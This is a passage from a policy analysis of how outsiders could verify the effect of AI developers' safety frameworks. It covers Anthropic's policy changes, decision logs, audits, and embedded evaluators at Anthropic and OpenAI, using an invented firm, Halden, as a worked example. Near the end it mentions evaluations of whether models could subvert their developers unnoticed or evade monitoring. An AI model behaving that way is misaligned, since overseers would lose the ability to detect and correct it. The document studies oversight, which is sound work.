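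The timing made critics suspect that Anthropic's security satisfied the new wording but not the old. They accepted that innocent explanations were possible, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. Others defended late changes in principle, arguing that a company learns most about a risk as it gets close and may honestly conclude that a requirement was too strict. The critics answered that outsiders need time to object before a weaker rule takes effect. In its changelog, Anthropic gives reasons for the change but not for making it that week.

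Because Anthropic dates and publishes each version, anyone can see what it removed and when. But the suspicion is about whether its security on 13 May met the old standard, and readers can't tell that from the texts. A sealed assessment against the old wording, filed before the tests on Opus 4, could have settled the question. The nearest public document is a list of planned security measures that Anthropic published in October 2024. It included simulated insider attacks and temporary rather than permanent access to model weights, but Anthropic called the plans non-binding and gave no completion dates.

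### The promise to define ASL-4 first

The release of Opus 4 also drew attention to Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next safety level, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic said it would describe the dangerous abilities at that level, and the tests that would give warning of them, before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. This was close to pre-registering a rule for interpreting test results, since Anthropic would have to define the next level of danger before it had a model that might reach it.

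On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the online publication Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company was treating the model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered warning tests, which the policy still lacked. The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing the board's role in approving changes.

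The dated texts resolve some of this. Anthropic's changelog lists the decision to drop the promise under version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, more than five months after the revision the spokesperson cited. Anthropic explains that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so keeping the promise would have added needless complexity. But its web page summarises that version as adding a general commitment to re-evaluate the thresholds, and does not mention the promise that this commitment replaced.

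By the time Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy no longer required it to define ASL-4 tests first. The promise may have come due before Anthropic dropped it, depending on when the model first triggered the ASL-3 tests. Anthropic could also argue that it never established that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model, because it applied the protections as a precaution when it could not rule out the need for them. A file with dated forecasts and test results would have made these questions much easier to settle.

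### Forecasts on the public record

Anthropic has required itself to make forecasts since 2023. Its first policy called for internal forecasts before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. The 2025 version asked for informal estimates of how a model would do on the same tasks in the next round of testing. Outsiders could score either kind of forecast if Anthropic released the numbers with their dates.

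Anthropic's published predictions are much looser. In September 2023 it saw "a real risk" that its next generation of models would qualify as ASL-3, and expected that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant within a year or two. It activated the requirements 20 months later, within that period. But neither statement gave a probability, and neither would have been wrong if the requirements had not become relevant by then.

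Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing the protections when its latest model did not need them, because it believed near-future models faced "an increasing risk" of needing them. This is the company's own account of preparing early to comply. It cannot be scored as a forecast because it gives no number or date and was published with Opus 4, when the answer was already known.

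Anthropic has also published something like one of the two release plans needed to compare its decisions with and without its policy. In October 2024, its plans for future ASL-3 safeguards described classifiers that it activated seven months later. In February 2026, it credited the policy with leading it to develop them. It has not published a plan from October 2024 showing what protections the business side would have chosen without the policy.

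The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are easier to grade. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic thinks falling short of them would "reflect poorly" on the company. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals, which were to launch ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention. However, these were goals for the company's own work rather than predictions of what its models would be able to do.

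Predicting capabilities is hard. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it could not confidently estimate how far a model was from a threshold with its techniques. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) likewise concluded that evaluations cannot reliably predict specific future capabilities. Developers may watch for a simpler ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one, but both could appear between one scheduled test and the next. Developers therefore have good reason to avoid confident forecasts, but even a forecast of 50% would be useful, because it would record that the company took the possibility seriously before it saw the results.

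### How a developer could game the file

A vague threshold lets a company argue about whether its forecast was correct once the file is opened. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that readers could take its new research threshold to mean either a doubling of AI progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity. It chose the first meaning, then revised the wording again in July because, it said, the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anyone who filed a forecast in March could have claimed either meaning. The two findings in November cause a similar problem, because a forecast that Mythos 5.2 would cross the threshold would have been wrong, but a forecast that Anthropic as a whole would cross it by the end of the year would have been right.

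The 2025 version of the policy set a numerical threshold: two years' growth in effective training compute within one year. Effective training compute combines computing power with better methods, and Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. This threshold would have been easier to score, although the 35-fold estimate rested partly on an informal guess. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy* recommends that Anthropic and other developers define verifiable thresholds, which forecasts also need.

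Companies could also choose forecasts for the impression they make. An honest forecast gets a better expected Brier score, but only slightly. If Halden believes the chance is 70% and reports that, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 95% to look vigilant, its expected score worsens only to about 0.27. A company that wanted to reassure customers might instead forecast too low a chance. Companies that judged the outcomes themselves might also be under pressure to find that the model had not crossed the threshold, so an outsider should apply the filed rule.

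Managers on the business side could distort their plan in either direction. They could name an unrealistically early launch date, which would make the framework seem to have delayed the launch. They could also include filters in the plan because they expect outsiders to read it, which would hide the framework's effect. Staff who have worked under a framework for years might include the filters sincerely, so two identical plans would not prove that the framework had no effect. Filing existing budgets and contracts with the plan would make it harder to fabricate.

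Trade secrets are an obstacle, since rivals would like to know a launch date or what an unannounced model can do. Sealing the file protects this information until the launch, when the dates lose most of their value, but details of costs and capabilities may remain sensitive. Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports offer one way to protect those details. Reviewers can see nearly everything and publish their criticisms, as long as they keep confidential details such as a model's size and cost to themselves. A reviewer with similar access could hold Halden's file and publish only the comparison, for example that the model came out six weeks later than the business side had planned, with filters that its plan had left out.

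## Decision logs and go/no-go records

A sealed file would show what Halden planned before its tests, but an analyst would need a decision log to learn how the company got from that plan to the launch. A decision log is a dated record, made at the time, of the options, reasons, objections and outcome of each decision. The most important entries cover go/no-go decisions, in which a company formally decides whether to proceed with, restrict, delay or stop a training run, an internal use or a release.

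Most risk management standards call for some recording and reporting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the unsolved problems at each stage of managing AI risks, from planning to mitigation, but omits recording and reporting to keep the work manageable. A developer that wanted a useful log would have to work out much of the format itself.

### What an entry should contain

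Nine fields would be enough. Here is how Halden might fill them in for its autumn launch, which the chief executive moved from 1 October to 20 October:

| Field | What it should hold | Halden's entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The day of the decision and the day of writing | Decided and logged on 12 September |
| Model | The exact version and its test result | Second release candidate; over the pathogen threshold in tests that ended on 28 August |
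| Option first proposed | Launch date, users and safeguards, with the proposer's name and the date | Release to all customers on 1 October without filters; head of sales, 20 August |
| Clause invoked | Section and version of the framework, and who raised it | Section 4.2, version 3: no release over this threshold until filters cover every product; head of safety, 5 September |
| Dissent | Objections from anyone who lost any part of the argument, in their own words | Head of sales: a rival will launch first. Head of safety: the programmers' interface needs filters too |
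| Estimated cost | Delay and lost revenue, estimated before the decision | 19 days; $4.75 million in postponed sales, of which $1.5 million lost for good |
| Outcome | What the company approved, and every reason that counted | Release on 20 October with filters on the consumer app; product ready for 1 October, so section 4.2 is the only reason for the delay |
| Exceptions granted | The requirement waived, who waived it and when the waiver ends | Programmers' interface may run without filters until 30 November; chief executive |
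| Later changes | Dated additions that leave the original text in place | 24 November: waiver extended to 31 January; chief executive |

The head of sales proposed his plan eight days before the tests ended, so it predates the dispute. The outcome field also has to include reasons outside the framework, such as a product that was not ready by 1 October.

Halden's finance staff calculated the larger cost figure, $4.75 million, by multiplying nineteen days by expected sales of $250,000 a day. But most customers who would have bought the model in early October will buy it later in the month, and the company loses only those who go to a rival, so $1.5 million is closer to what the delay cost. A developer that wanted to advertise its sacrifice would quote the larger figure. An entry with both figures lets a reader check them against actual sales a few months later.

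The last two fields cover Halden's breach of its framework. The chief executive waived the clause for one product and then let the waiver continue. Waivers without an end date are especially hard to follow up. A retired goal in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) let staff use a new model internally before its audit was complete, but required a completed audit and a second approval within "a reasonable period of time". If a log entry gave a date instead, a reader could check whether the second approval came on time.

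The same archive contains a real example of the later-changes field. In April 2026 Anthropic set a deadline of 15 May for a preliminary study of what its work would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September and gave two reasons. It wanted to use the same staff and resources for a broader list of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety, and early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In July it corrected a typing error that had put the deadline at 15 September, according to the change list on its roadmap page (Anthropic, 2026). In October it judged that it had broadly achieved the goal, although it had done little on physical security.

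Readers can see the original plan, its replacement, the reason for the change and the result. The archive omits who proposed the change and whether anyone objected, and the decision concerned a research schedule rather than a release. But Anthropic evidently can publish a superseded plan next to its replacement, which is the format a release log would need.

### The reversal rate

Once a log contains enough entries, an analyst can calculate the reversal rate, the share of reviewed proposals that the review blocked or altered:

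reversal rate = proposals blocked or altered ÷ proposals reviewed

If Halden reviews 20 launches and changes three, its reversal rate is 15%. The company has to decide beforehand what counts as a change, or even a request for a new paragraph in the user guide will raise the rate. It could sensibly count only changes to the users or safeguards and delays longer than its usual slippage. Some reversals will be unrelated to the framework, such as when a review stops a launch over a software fault. The clause field separates those cases from overrides.

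Suppose Halden's log shows 20 reviews and no reversals. It is tempting to conclude that the review never changes anything, but 20 cases are too few for that. If the review has a long-run chance *r* of changing any one proposal, and the cases are independent, the probability of 20 reviews without a reversal is

(1 − r)²⁰

At a true rate of 10%, this comes to about 12%, so a clean log would be unremarkable. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean log, set the probability to 5% and solve for *r*:

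r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With only five clean reviews, it could be as high as 45%. Halden would need 59 clean reviews to bring the upper limit below 5%, which would take almost ten years at six major launches a year. By then its models, its staff and probably its framework would have changed, so the early reviews would be weak evidence about the framework then in use.

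Even if an analyst knew the true rate, a low one would have at least three possible explanations. One is that the framework is too weak to block anything. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, the median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Reviewers could approve every proposal without breaching such a framework.

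Staff may also have adjusted their plans before proposing them (anticipatory compliance), or the proposals may have been harmless. The log entries can help distinguish these explanations. If the proposals were harmless, the model field will show test results far below the thresholds. If the framework is weak, some models will be at or over a threshold and somebody will have objected, but the launches will have gone ahead unchanged. Under anticipatory compliance, the models will be just as dangerous, but the first proposals will already include the safeguards. An analyst would then need older drafts and budgets to find out why the safeguards were included.

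Sorting entries this way shrinks the sample further. If 14 of Halden's 20 models were far from any threshold, only six reviews would have tested the framework. Six reviews without a reversal are compatible with a true reversal rate of up to 39%.

A high rate is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the sales team asks for dates it does not expect to get, or that nobody has told product managers what the framework requires. Companies can also change the rate by changing what they review. If Halden counted 180 routine software updates alongside its 20 launches, three reversals would give a rate of 1.5% instead of 15%. Setting a target for the rate would therefore be a bad idea, because staff could meet it without changing any launch that mattered.

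### Records of Decision in US environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires American federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. The published statement has to compare the proposal with a reasonable range of alternatives, including taking no action, so it names the options the agency turned down.

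Under government-wide rules from 1978, the agency then had to publish a Record of Decision. In it, the agency had to state its decision, name all the alternatives it had considered, identify the one best for the environment and discuss the factors it had weighed. It also had to state whether it had adopted all practicable means of limiting environmental harm and, if not, why not. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew those rules in 2025, so the details now depend on each agency's own procedures.

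If an agency approved a large logging plan, a reader of the Record could find the smaller plan that would have done less damage and the agency's reasons for rejecting it. The 1978 rules also required the draft impact statement to identify the agency's preferred option, if it had one. A researcher could compare the draft with the Record to measure how often agencies changed their minds during the review (the reversal rate).

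The comparison misses a lot. The Council has estimated that fewer than 1% of environmental reviews under the Act involve a full impact statement. An agency can often avoid one by redesigning a project until its effects no longer count as significant. The redesign may be good for the environment, but the original design never appears in a Record of Decision. The agency also drafts the list of alternatives and can include some that nobody would choose, which makes its preferred option look moderate. A developer could similarly enter an implausible plan in the first-proposal field.

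An agency does not have to choose the option it names as better. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Act prescribes a process, not a result. An agency that has properly described the environmental harm may decide that other benefits outweigh it.

Studies have found that the process had some influence on decisions, though it varied. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, found that impact statements had more effect where environmental specialists inside an agency could draw on pressure from outside groups and the courts. A 1997 Council on Environmental Quality review of the Act's first 25 years concluded that the law had made agencies examine the consequences of their projects more closely and had given the public a way to take part. It also found that the process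 often began too late to be fully effective and that many officials treated the statement as a compliance requirement. Both studies relied heavily on participants' accounts, and neither could show which projects the agencies would have built without the law.

Decision-makers have occasionally described this effect directly. James Watkins, then US energy secretary, told Congress in 1992 that the Act had protected him from pressure to commit too early to a technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. His testimony is better evidence than general praise for the law because he identified the decision and the pressure. But cuts to the nuclear arsenal had reduced the need for tritium at about the same time, which would have made waiting easier even without the Act.

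The main lesson of the Record of Decision for AI developers is that a rule can make an organisation name the option it rejected. Naming that option doesn't establish that the review influenced the choice. Taylor's findings suggest that a review's influence depends partly on who else can read the document and act on it.

### What developers must already record

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with EU law. Those that do must write a Model Report before they place such a model on the market. In the part called "Reasons for proceeding", they must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how they decided to go ahead, including whether input from outsiders informed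 the decision.

Nothing in that list requires a company to disclose the option it rejected. Halden could accurately describe its meeting on 12 September and explain why a launch on 20 October was acceptable without mentioning that the sales team had wanted to launch on 1 October without filters. The duty also applies only to models that reach the market, so a company that shelved a model because of its framework would not have to write a Model Report about that decision, even though such a report would be the most informative kind.

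Other parts of the Code come closer to a decision log. Whenever a developer updates a Model Report, it has to add a dated changelog with reasons. At least once a year after a model reaches the market, the developer must also assess how well it has followed its framework, including any failures to do so and the reasons for them. Halden's waiver for the programmers' interface would have to appear in that assessment. The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

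The Code requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk management, but the ten-year rule comes before the sentence on key decisions and does not clearly cover them. Developers need not collect this information in one place until the AI Office requests it, so a company could end up writing its account of a decision years later from whatever messages and minutes had survived. The Code does not explicitly require developers to record rejected options here either, though a company might include them in its account of a key decision.

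For serious incidents, by contrast, the introductory text of the European Commission's Code says that companies cannot wait until afterwards to document them, because the relevant information is often dispersed and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by then. Information about an argument over a launch date is also often dispersed and may be lost in the same way.

California's SB 53 makes more information public but requires less about each decision. Under the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must describe in its framework how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments and their results,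 the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil its framework.

A developer could report a delay or a cancelled feature among those other steps, but the law does not require it to say what it had originally planned. Companies must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. When a company redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years, but this rule does not require it to record the option it rejected.

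SB 53 could still make voluntary logs more credible. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they comply with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A large developer that logged an override that never happened would risk a penalty as well as its reputation. The same rule gives lawyers a reason to advise against publishing entries, since any entry could be challenged as misleading.

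Anthropic has set a much broader goal in its roadmap, which is to keep "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities". AI systems would search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic announced the goal in February 2026, and it was still open on 19 October, with a target date of 1 January 2027.

These records are meant to catch theft, sabotage and tampering, and the goal does not mention go/no-go decisions or rejected options. They could still help an investigator by showing who started a training run, who stopped it and when, with dates that nobody had picked to support a claim about safety. If Halden kept such records, they might show engineers preparing the model for 1 October and then stopping on 12 September. They would show why the engineers stopped only if someone had written down the reason.

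### How a log can fail

Staff may write entries after they know how the launch turned out. In November, they could describe the October delay as a firm stand on safety even if the company had run short of chips. Halden can make this harder by requiring the head of sales to file his proposal, and finance its cost estimate, before the review meets. It could also include a hash of the previous entry in each new one and send the latest hash to an outsider every week. Anyone who later altered an old entry, or inserted a new one between two others, would change every later hash, and the outsider's copies would no longer match. The hashes can expose changes made after the company files an entry, but they can't show whether the original entry was honest.

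People can also settle a matter before the formal decision meeting. If the heads of safety and sales agree by phone on a 20 October release, the log will show only that the review approved a proposal for that date without change. Auto-deleting chats can also hide how a decision was reached. In 2023 a US federal judge found that Google, which had a duty to preserve evidence for an antitrust case, had let employees decide whether to keep chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours.

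Halden could set up its systems so that nobody can release a model without a log entry number, which would at least guarantee an entry for every launch. To capture abandoned launches too, the company could require an entry as soon as a team books computing capacity for a launch or gives a customer a date. If the team then drops the plan, somebody has to explain the open entry. An auditor or embedded evaluator could compare the log with calendars and bookings to look for decisions missing from the log.

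Legal privilege could keep even an honest decision log from courts and regulators. In the United States, it protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice, so a company that ran its launch reviews through its legal department could try to withhold the whole record. In 2022 the Justice Department accused Google of teaching employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails so that the emails would appear privileged, which Google disputed. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so Halden could record the proposal, the clause and the outcome in an ordinary business document and keep its lawyers' advice in a separate file. It would have to do this from the start, because separating the two after a lawsuit begins would invite disputes over which sentences are privileged.

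A log may also be written on time, complete and open to inspection but contain only reasons to proceed. This could easily happen if a company built its log around the EU's Model Report, which requires a justification for going ahead but not the case against. The person who writes the entry has usually just won the argument and may summarise the objections in a line, or leave them out because the meeting seemed to resolve them. Halden's head of safety should therefore write any dissent herself or sign a statement that she has none, because an empty field could mean that she agreed, was away or wasn't asked.

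## Outside audits and embedded evaluators

Halden's own staff write its log, so outsiders would want someone independent to check it. Other industries use compliance reviews, in which an outside party checks whether a company follows its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Homewood and colleagues, adapts this method to AI developers. By May 2025, two developers, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews. A separate adequacy review would assess whether the framework would keep risks acceptable.

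### A compliance review, step by step

The reviewer first sets the scope by listing every commitment in the framework and deciding how to test each one. Many commitments are too vague to grade as written, so the reviewer can instead break them down into controls, which are specific measures that somebody can check. For Halden's rule about filters, one control might be that a named engineer confirms the filters on each product before launch. Another might be that the release system rejects any launch without that confirmation.

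Organisation charts and board minutes describe how the company means to govern itself. Approval emails and process documents give some idea of whether it does. Message threads, system logs and test results show most directly what happened, but they are also the most confidential. A reviewer who saw only the charts and minutes could establish that Halden has a launch committee, but might not learn whether it discussed the filters before a particular launch.

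Interviews can fill some of the gaps, because employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior management. But they may also hold back because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or stand to gain financially from a launch. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, whistleblower protections and a clear explanation of what staff are free to share.

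The reviewer then tests a random set of controls, and the size of that set matters. Suppose Halden has 40 controls, four of which have stopped working, and the reviewer tests ten. The chance that all four are among the 30 untested controls is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

Testing 20 controls would cut the chance of missing all four to about 5%.

For each commitment, the reviewer reports a pass, a failure or something in between, or explains that the wording is too vague to judge. The company can keep the result private, announce only that a review took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. It can also decide in advance to hold back certain launches until it has fixed any failures. Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions:

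| Part of the review | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level papers such as organisation charts and board minutes | Those papers, internal procedures and staff interviews | All of these, daily communications, system logs and technical tests |
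| Method | Grade the framework as written | Short list of controls | Full list of controls |
| Publication | Statement that a review took place | Overall result for the public, summary for key parties | Summary for the public, details for key parties |
| Response to failures | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
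| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and protect secrets, but they know little about advanced AI. Evaluation firms have the opposite strengths, so the fuller versions combine the two. A weakness of annual reviews is that staff may behave better when they know one is coming. Tying reviews to launches would encourage that better behaviour when it is most useful, but companies would probably resist because a slow review could delay a release.

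Even the minimalist version might uncover Halden's breach in October if the minutes recorded the API waiver. The comprehensive version very likely would. But a reviewer could complete every row of the table without learning that the sales team had wanted to launch on 1 October with no filters.

### How far to trust an audit

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor relied on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At AAL-1, which the paper described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out significant deception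 by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

An audit's assurance level matters for evidence about launches because a first proposal written for show could mislead an auditor who accepted company documents at face value. An auditor working below AAL-4 could still catch this by checking the proposed date against a customer's contract or a supplier's invoice.

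Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover how a company makes safety decisions, and they include governance records and staff interviews in the access auditors should have. Such an audit could therefore examine go/no-go decisions. But its purpose is to verify the company's claims and to compare its practices with its policies, the law and good industry practice. An auditor could test a claim that Halden's framework had delayed a launch only if Halden had made that claim.

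The industry's own guidance is narrower. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, leaves broader auditing practices and regulatory compliance out of its report on outside assessments. The functions it describes include confirmation, in which outsiders check how a developer carried out its own assessment, and robustness, in which they test a safety claim with different methods. An outsider could do both jobs well on Halden's pathogen tests without seeing a launch plan.

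### Questions that would test the framework's effect

An auditor with access to Halden's records would not have to do much more to investigate the counterfactual effect. Three additions to the usual work would cover most of it:

| Part of the audit | Usual question about compliance | Added question about effect |
|---|---|---|
| Launch records | Did the release have the required safeguards? | How did it differ from the first proposal, and what caused each difference? |
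| Sampling | Did staff follow the procedure for refusals and waivers? | How many proposals with similar test results went ahead unchanged? |
| Interviews | Do the responsible staff understand and follow the rules? | What would the product team have launched, and when, without the rules? |

Halden's October launch would do badly on the usual question about launch records because of the breach, but better on the added question because of the delay. The auditor should publish both answers, since a reader who saw only the breach might conclude that Halden ignores its framework, and one who saw only the delay might conclude that Halden obeys it.

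Companies have an obvious reason to show auditors the times they said no. Suppose Halden has made 50 go/no-go decisions over several years, including decisions about training and internal use, and the filter rule changed five of them. Seeing only those five could lead an auditor to overestimate the rule's effect. The auditor therefore draws 15 of the 45 unchanged approvals at random and finds five in which the rule applied but Halden went ahead without filters. That suggests about 15 such cases among all 45, so the rule changed five of the roughly 20 decisions where it was needed, or about 25%. A sample of 15 gives only a rough estimate, and with so few decisions the auditor would do better to read them all. That would also turn up proposals that already included filters, which may be signs of anticipatory compliance.

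Product staff know best what the business side wanted, and the auditor should interview them apart from the safety team and from one another. It would help to ask each of them to describe the plan as of August before anyone mentions the framework. If several people separately remember a 1 October launch and a finished product, their accounts support the claim that the framework overrode the business plan. If they remember serious bugs, the auditor can check the bug list. Neither group is neutral, since safety staff may want to credit the framework and a product manager who was running late may find it convenient to blame it.

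### The first embedded evaluators

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models remotely or read what a developer chose to send them. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. In September 2026 Amodei proposed putting such evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

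OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher there for three weeks in the summer, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the computers the researchers used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public.

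Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge publicly. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator in it so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier.

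On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research specialises in AI systems that covertly work against their developers. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire examines their internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its agreement, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length from Apollo's and OpenAI's announcements.

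| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Publication | Covers release decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI: one researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI's internal monitoring system | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions | No |
| METR at Anthropic: six staff, from October | Much like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Possibly |
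| SecureBio at Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI: six staff, four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | Whether models could subvert their developers unnoticed | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No |
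| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Reports to follow | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Not yet |
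| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | No |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what would be needed to test the framework's effect. METR's staff can examine company practices and have much the same access as the people who assess risk for Anthropic. They could therefore ask how a Risk Report, or an approval between reports, changed a release plan. But the announced terms do not include this task, and the staff cannot see legally privileged material, which might include some of the arguments over a launch.

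### What OpenAI's assessments leave out

The published scopes of the four assessments at OpenAI show that none checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. Apollo, for instance, will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The results could matter a great deal to a release decision, but Apollo could confirm all four without learning what OpenAI's leaders did with the evidence.

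The terms also fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Mother Jones has a stake in the matter, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce also describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

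OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request a formal statement about something they learn informally. OpenAI says its protocols balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight and the independence of the assessments. It also stresses that these first projects focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

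GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, shares OpenAI's focus. It recommends that developers start with at least three subjects: how they monitor their AI agents, which permissions and security controls apply to those agents, and how well aligned their models are. It also calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. The three starting subjects do not include go/no-go decisions, but evaluators have reason to care about them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings "carry little weight in actual decisions".

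Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results inform release decisions. They have not settled the details, and the assessment's value will depend on what information Transluce receives. Dated records of a launch plan from before and after the results came in could let Transluce look for changes the results caused, whereas a flowchart of the approval process would show only that someone is supposed to read the results.

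The second assessment may also need different publication rules. Under the first assessment's rules, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model that OpenAI decided not to release because of its framework would normally be in that category, so the same rule could keep the clearest kind of override out of a public report.

### Independence, small teams and redactions

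Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them. An evaluator that wanted further work would have reason to be gentle, since a company it embarrassed might not invite it back. In ordinary auditing, payment adds to the problem because a reviewer may depend on a large client or sell it other services. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking money from OpenAI either, but OpenAI pays for its computing and must approve each member of the team.

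METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company and keep its access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited was too small and too loosely worded to show much about overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has announced for any evaluator. This evidence comes from only one company and one evaluator, and outsiders cannot see which criticisms METR might have softened to protect the relationship.

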